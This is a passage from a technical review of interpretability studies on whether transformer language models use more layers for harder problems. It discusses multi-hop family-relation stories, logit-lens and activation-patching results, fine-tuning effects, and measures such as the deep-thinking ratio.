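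### Stories with a known number of steps

An AIME problem differs from a HellaSwag question in far more than the number of steps. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used a task that let them control the number of steps. Each story describes a chain of family relations and ends just before the word that completes it. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son called John and John has a sister called Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The 14 possible answers are all single tokens, so the model has to answer without writing out any steps.

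The study generated 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. With the logit lens, family words became readable about two thirds of the way through the layers. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the lens's accuracy and the probability of family words began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most of the smaller models, both began to rise at the same layer for every length, but these models performed poorly on all the stories.

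When a fixed threshold is used to mark where accuracy rises, the rise can appear to come later on a harder task only because accuracy is lower overall. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from zero at layer 20 to its highest value at layer 28, which is 80 per cent on short stories and 20 per cent on long ones. It passes 10 per cent at layer 21 for the short stories and at layer 24 for the long ones, although both rises start and finish at the same layers. Dividing each curve by its highest value would remove this effect.

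The lens results also depend on whether researchers compare readings with the correct answer or with the model's own output. On ten-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning's top reading was correct up to 50 per cent of the time at intermediate layers, but only 10 per cent at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suggest this happened because the prompt format differed from those used in the model's training. A settling rule would count the correct intermediate readings as unsettled because they differ from the model's final output.

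#### Tracing the relations through the layers

Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to find out when information moves between positions. They started with stories that contain only brothers and sisters. In such a story, changing one "brother" to "father" can change the answer from "brother" to "uncle". They then ran the changed story again, but replaced the state at one layer and position with the state from the original story. If $g$ is the logit of the original prediction minus the logit of the new one, the recovery score is

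$$R = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{changed}}}{g_{\text{original}} - g_{\text{changed}}}\right\}$$

If $g$ is 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed story and 1 after patching, the score is 0.5. A high score at the changed word indicates that later positions do not yet hold its information, or that the final token will read it directly from there. A high score at the final token indicates that the information has already arrived there. In layers where both scores are low, the information is being mixed into other positions.

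In most of the pretrained models the researchers examined, information left the changed word at an earlier layer when the story was longer. On average, it also reached the final token earlier, which may leave more layers to work out the answer. Information also left the changed word earlier in stories with a wider range of relations, but it did not reach the final token earlier. They used at most 30 stories per setting, and only those in which the change altered the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction was right.

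These results suggest that a model can use more layers for a harder problem by starting earlier instead of finishing later. If a model uses layers 12 to 24 for a short story and layers 8 to 24 for a long one, it uses four more layers for the long story, but a measure that records only the last layer needed gives 24 for both.

The study's results also depended on the choice of measure. When the researchers calculated relative contributions and cosines for the same stories, the differences between short and long stories in the pretrained models were small and varied between model families. Relative contributions were slightly larger for long stories in some middle and later layers when averaged over all tokens, but not at the final token, where the input first specifies which relation the model has to work out. These measures alone would have provided little evidence of adjustment in models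 where the researchers found some using other methods.

### What fine-tuning changes

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories to predict only the answer. They replaced the names with numbered labels so that the models couldn't memorise who was related to whom. They trained one version with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and another with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. They added these matrices only to the attention sublayers.

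| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stories of 2 to 10 hops | Solved | Solved |
| Stories of 11 to 15 hops | No loss of accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia text (15.6 before training) | 15.7 | Over 1,000 |
| Where the lens's accuracy rises | At similar layers for all lengths | Later for longer stories, especially in larger models |
| Layers that mix information between positions | More for longer stories | More for longer stories, and more overall |

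For models fine-tuned with LoRA, patching gives evidence that depth use depends on difficulty, but the lens does not. Both kinds of training made the models start mixing information earlier and finish integrating it later when the chain was longer. The cosine similarity between updates and the residual stream was also markedly lower for longer stories in almost all the fine-tuned models, so this measure can vary with difficulty when the effect is large enough.

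Full fine-tuning may have produced the stronger effect because it freed layers from general language modeling. The early layers of a general language model seem to assemble words from tokens before much information moves between positions. The LoRA models kept this phase, whereas the fully fine-tuned models mixed information between positions at all depths and lost their ability to predict ordinary text. Curth and colleagues conclude that the need to preserve general language ability probably limits which layers can help with harder reasoning.

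They also suggest that the fully fine-tuned models failed on longer stories because they had no unused layers left. Overfitting could also explain the failure, since training repeated the same 1,000 stories 20 times and could change every weight. The longer stories may also be easier than their hop counts imply. The family trees have only three generations, so long chains contain many siblings, and adding a sibling usually doesn't change the answer.

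### When a hop is not a step

Hop counts are even less reliable for questions about real facts, because a model may reach the answer without going through the chain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Layer-Order Inversion* using MQuAKE, the dataset on which the depth score was flat. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state from one prompt into another and takes the model's continuation as evidence of what the state contains. The table gives the average first layer at which two entities became decodable in Llama 3 8B, without filtering the continuations. It covers only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it also recalled each separate fact.

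| Hops | First intermediate entity, at the question's subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In the two-hop questions, the intermediate entity becomes readable before the final answer, as it should if the model works through the chain, but in the four-hop questions the final answer becomes readable first. By this measure, the answer also becomes readable after fewer layers when the question is longer.

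*Layer-Order Inversion* explains the result as broad recall in shallow layers, followed by selection of the relevant knowledge in deeper attention layers. A long question mentions several relations, which might suggest the answer before the model has identified every intermediate entity. Continuations from shallow layers are noisy, but the inversion in four-hop questions remained after the researchers filtered out doubtful continuations. The flat depth score on MQuAKE is therefore weak evidence about how models handle problems that must be solved step by step.

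When a task requires successive steps, models can learn to perform them in successive layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes models trained on a controlled k-hop task. Intervening on the first entity in the chain had the strongest effect in layer 1, and intervening on the second mainly affected layers 2 and 3. Entities further along the chain mattered in still later layers.

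The paper also proves a lower limit for transformers whose attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting entity. In the worst case, the product of the number of layers, the width, the number of attention heads and the numerical precision must grow in proportion to the number of hops. If the other three are fixed, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the hops. Some sets of relations allow shortcuts that need fewer layers, so the limit doesn't apply to every question with many hops.

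### Easy and hard tokens

Differences in depth are clearer between individual tokens than between whole tasks. Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. Determiners reached the top rank about 15 layers before nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the top-ranked token was almost twice as likely to match the final token if the final token was a function word or punctuation mark.

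The lens tends to predict frequent words in early layers, so this comparison does not separate the difficulty of a prediction from the frequency of the word. A better test would compare the same word in contexts where it is easy to predict and contexts where it is hard to predict.

Facts with multi-token answers come closer to such a test. After a prompt about the location of the Statue of Liberty, a model has to recall the answer to produce "New", but "City" is easy to predict after "New York". In Pythia 6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer became the top reading at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Frequency is a less likely explanation here, since most parts of names are not among the most common tokens. Single-token answers needed about 15 layers in Pythia and 20 in Llama 3 8B, while the first token of a longer answer needed about 25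 in both.

The averages for the three positions come from 409, 846 and 924 prompts, so they don't describe the same set of facts. Gupta and colleagues also included only correct predictions, because when an answer is wrong, it is hard to tell where it ends or whether the model was recalling a fact at all. This leaves out the facts that were too hard for the model.

For comparison, another language model, Gemini 2.5, identified wrong answers that were still attempts at a fact and marked where each one ended. The first token still needed more layers than the second in two-token answers, and more than the third in three-token answers. But answers with several tokens no longer needed more layers to begin than single-token ones. The difference between tokens within an answer is therefore more robust than the finding that longer answers need more layers to begin.

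Chen and colleagues show a similar pattern within one answer by GPT-OSS-120B to a science question. Words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while tokens that follow "+" or "=" settle late. The number 13, which is part of the answer, settles earlier when the model repeats it and can copy it from the preceding text.

In multiple-choice questions, the depth also depends on which part of the task a researcher measures. Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options reach the top ranks within about the first half of the model, and that the model chooses between them later. If the letters A to D are all in the top five tokens of both the reading and the final output, the overlap is at least 0.8. A rule that requires an overlap of 0.3 would therefore count the prediction as settled before the model had chosen an answer, however hard the question was.

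### How averaging and written reasoning hide the difference

Averaging over a whole answer can almost completely hide differences between tokens. Suppose the answer to an easy problem has 100 tokens, of which 95 settle at layer 12 and 5 at layer 28. The average is layer 12.8. If the answer to a harder problem is the same length but has twice as many tokens that settle at layer 28, the average rises only to 13.6.

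Written reasoning can remove even this small difference. If the model solves the harder problem in 200 tokens, 10 of which settle late, the average is again 12.8. The model does the extra work by writing a longer answer. Most of the tokens in that answer may also be easy, because they repeat earlier results or connect one step to the next.

Curth and colleagues therefore suspect that Hu and colleagues missed differences in depth because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty loosely. Both criticisms are reasonable, but neither shows that a difference existed. The family-story study found only limited evidence that pretrained models adjust their depth to difficulty, even with one-token answers and a known number of hops.

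Difficulty can be easy to detect from a model's states over a whole answer, without counting layers. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) takes the states at one layer, three quarters of the way up the model, and measures how many dimensions they occupy over a written answer. This number separated the easiest from the hardest problems in a 500-problem version of MATH. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.90 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.96 for one with 7 billion. The larger model was correct on nearly half of its attempts at the hard problems, so the measure wasn't simply detecting failure.

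Results for models working as agents also depend on the method. Cui and Luo skipped layers while Qwen3-30B-Thinking worked through a programming task over four turns. In the first turn, the middle and deeper layers had little effect on later tokens. By the fourth turn, layers 10 to 45 were much more important. Cui and Luo found the same trend in other tasks and with another model, and they interpret it as a response to growing complexity.

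However, later turns also have longer inputs. The measure of how skipping a layer affects later layers is a maximum over positions, so it could rise with length alone. Comparing the same number of positions in each turn would help separate the effects of length and complexity.

Cui and Luo applied Hu and colleagues' three rules to research, programming and table-processing tasks. Under each rule, the effective depth of Qwen3-30B-Thinking varied by at most two layers across the tasks. For GLM-4.5-Air, the cosine rule gave layer 13 on research tasks and layer 34 on the other two, while the KL rule gave 31, 32 and 36. The tasks differ in kind, and their relative difficulty isn't known, but the results show that effective depth can seem fixed in one model and depend strongly on the task in another.

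An ordinary model runs the same layers for every input, which may not suit every problem. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) describes a method that can skip or repeat a pretrained model's layers for each input. On harder datasets, the method used early, middle and late layers more evenly, especially in models with 8 billion parameters. This suggests that hard problems benefit from a wider range of layers when an external method chooses them.

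The link between difficulty and depth can be more consistent outside language. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found that, on average, models for tabular data settle at later layers on harder tasks.

### Success is not the same as difficulty

Chen and colleagues tested whether the deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens in an answer that settle in the last layers, predicts accuracy, not whether harder problems use more depth. They used eight model settings and four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions. They generated 25 answers to each question, sorted the answers into five groups by ratio, and correlated the ratio with the groups' average accuracy.

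The ratio's correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model setting and test, compared with −0.594 for the number of tokens in the answer and 0.605 for the best measure of the model's confidence. The ratio's correlation was negative in two cases, both on AIME 2024, for GPT-OSS-20B at its medium reasoning setting (−0.192) and Qwen3-30B-Thinking (−0.657).

A correlation across five group averages is imprecise. It has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and 12 of the 32 correlations do. Averaging within the groups also removes most of the variation between individual answers, so the ratio would be much worse at predicting whether a single answer is correct than these correlations suggest.

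The correlations are also with accuracy, not with the difficulty of the question. If harder questions led to more deep tokens and more mistakes, and nothing else affected the ratio, the ratio would correlate negatively with accuracy. A positive correlation could even mean that easier questions have higher ratios. For example, all answers to an easy question might have a ratio of 0.20, with 90 per cent of them right, while all answers to a hard question have a ratio of 0.10, with 10 per cent right. Sorting the answers together would give a positive correlation, even though right and wrong answers to the same question have the same ratio.

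Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues generated 48 answers to each question, kept the half with the highest ratios in their first 50 tokens, and took the most common result from that half. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this method was 94.7 per cent accurate, compared with 92.7 per cent for the most common result among all 48 answers, and it used about half as many tokens. In eight such comparisons with two models, it was more accurate in six, by up to 3.4 percentage points, and equally accurate in two.

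This is modest evidence that a model's answers to a given question are more often right when it uses more depth. Testing whether models use more depth on harder questions would require averaging the ratio over all answers to each question, including the wrong ones, and comparing that average with an independent measure of difficulty.

### Training models to use later layers for later steps

Small models trained only on arithmetic can use more depth for later steps, although Csordás and colleagues found no such pattern in large language models. They trained the ordinary transformer described earlier and a mixture-of-experts universal transformer (MoEUT), which reuses the same weights at different depths. They trained one version of each to predict both the questions and the answers, and another to predict only the answers. The ordinary transformer used more of its layers when it learned to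 predict only the answers.

In all four models, erasing the residual stream at individual tokens showed greater depth for later steps of the calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, especially when it was trained to predict only the answers.

Shared weights may explain the stronger effect in MoEUT, because they let the model reuse an operation in later layers. An ordinary transformer that has learned to multiply in layer 5 must learn the operation again to multiply in layer 9.

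The models also differed in accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those they had trained on:

| Model | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

MoEUT was the best model when it learned only the answers but the worst when it also learned the questions. It used more of its depth than the ordinary transformer in both cases, so greater use of depth doesn't guarantee better results on longer problems. The evidence about depth comes from only four examples, and all the models answered one of them wrongly.

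Fine-tuning an existing language model had much less effect. After Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic, skipping later layers had a larger maximum effect on later tokens, which seemed to show deeper computation. In individual examples, however, the effect had changed only at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

On the family stories, by contrast, full fine-tuning substantially changed how the models used depth. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and Curth and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high. Their models also lost the ability to predict ordinary text, so the larger change may have required overwriting much of what the models had learned.

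The arithmetic experiments don't show whether the training objective or the architecture is the main reason large language models seem to use a fixed depth. Even the ordinary transformer that learned to predict the questions used somewhat more depth for later steps, so training only on arithmetic may be part of the explanation. Training both designs on general text and then testing them on problems with a controlled number of steps would help separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.
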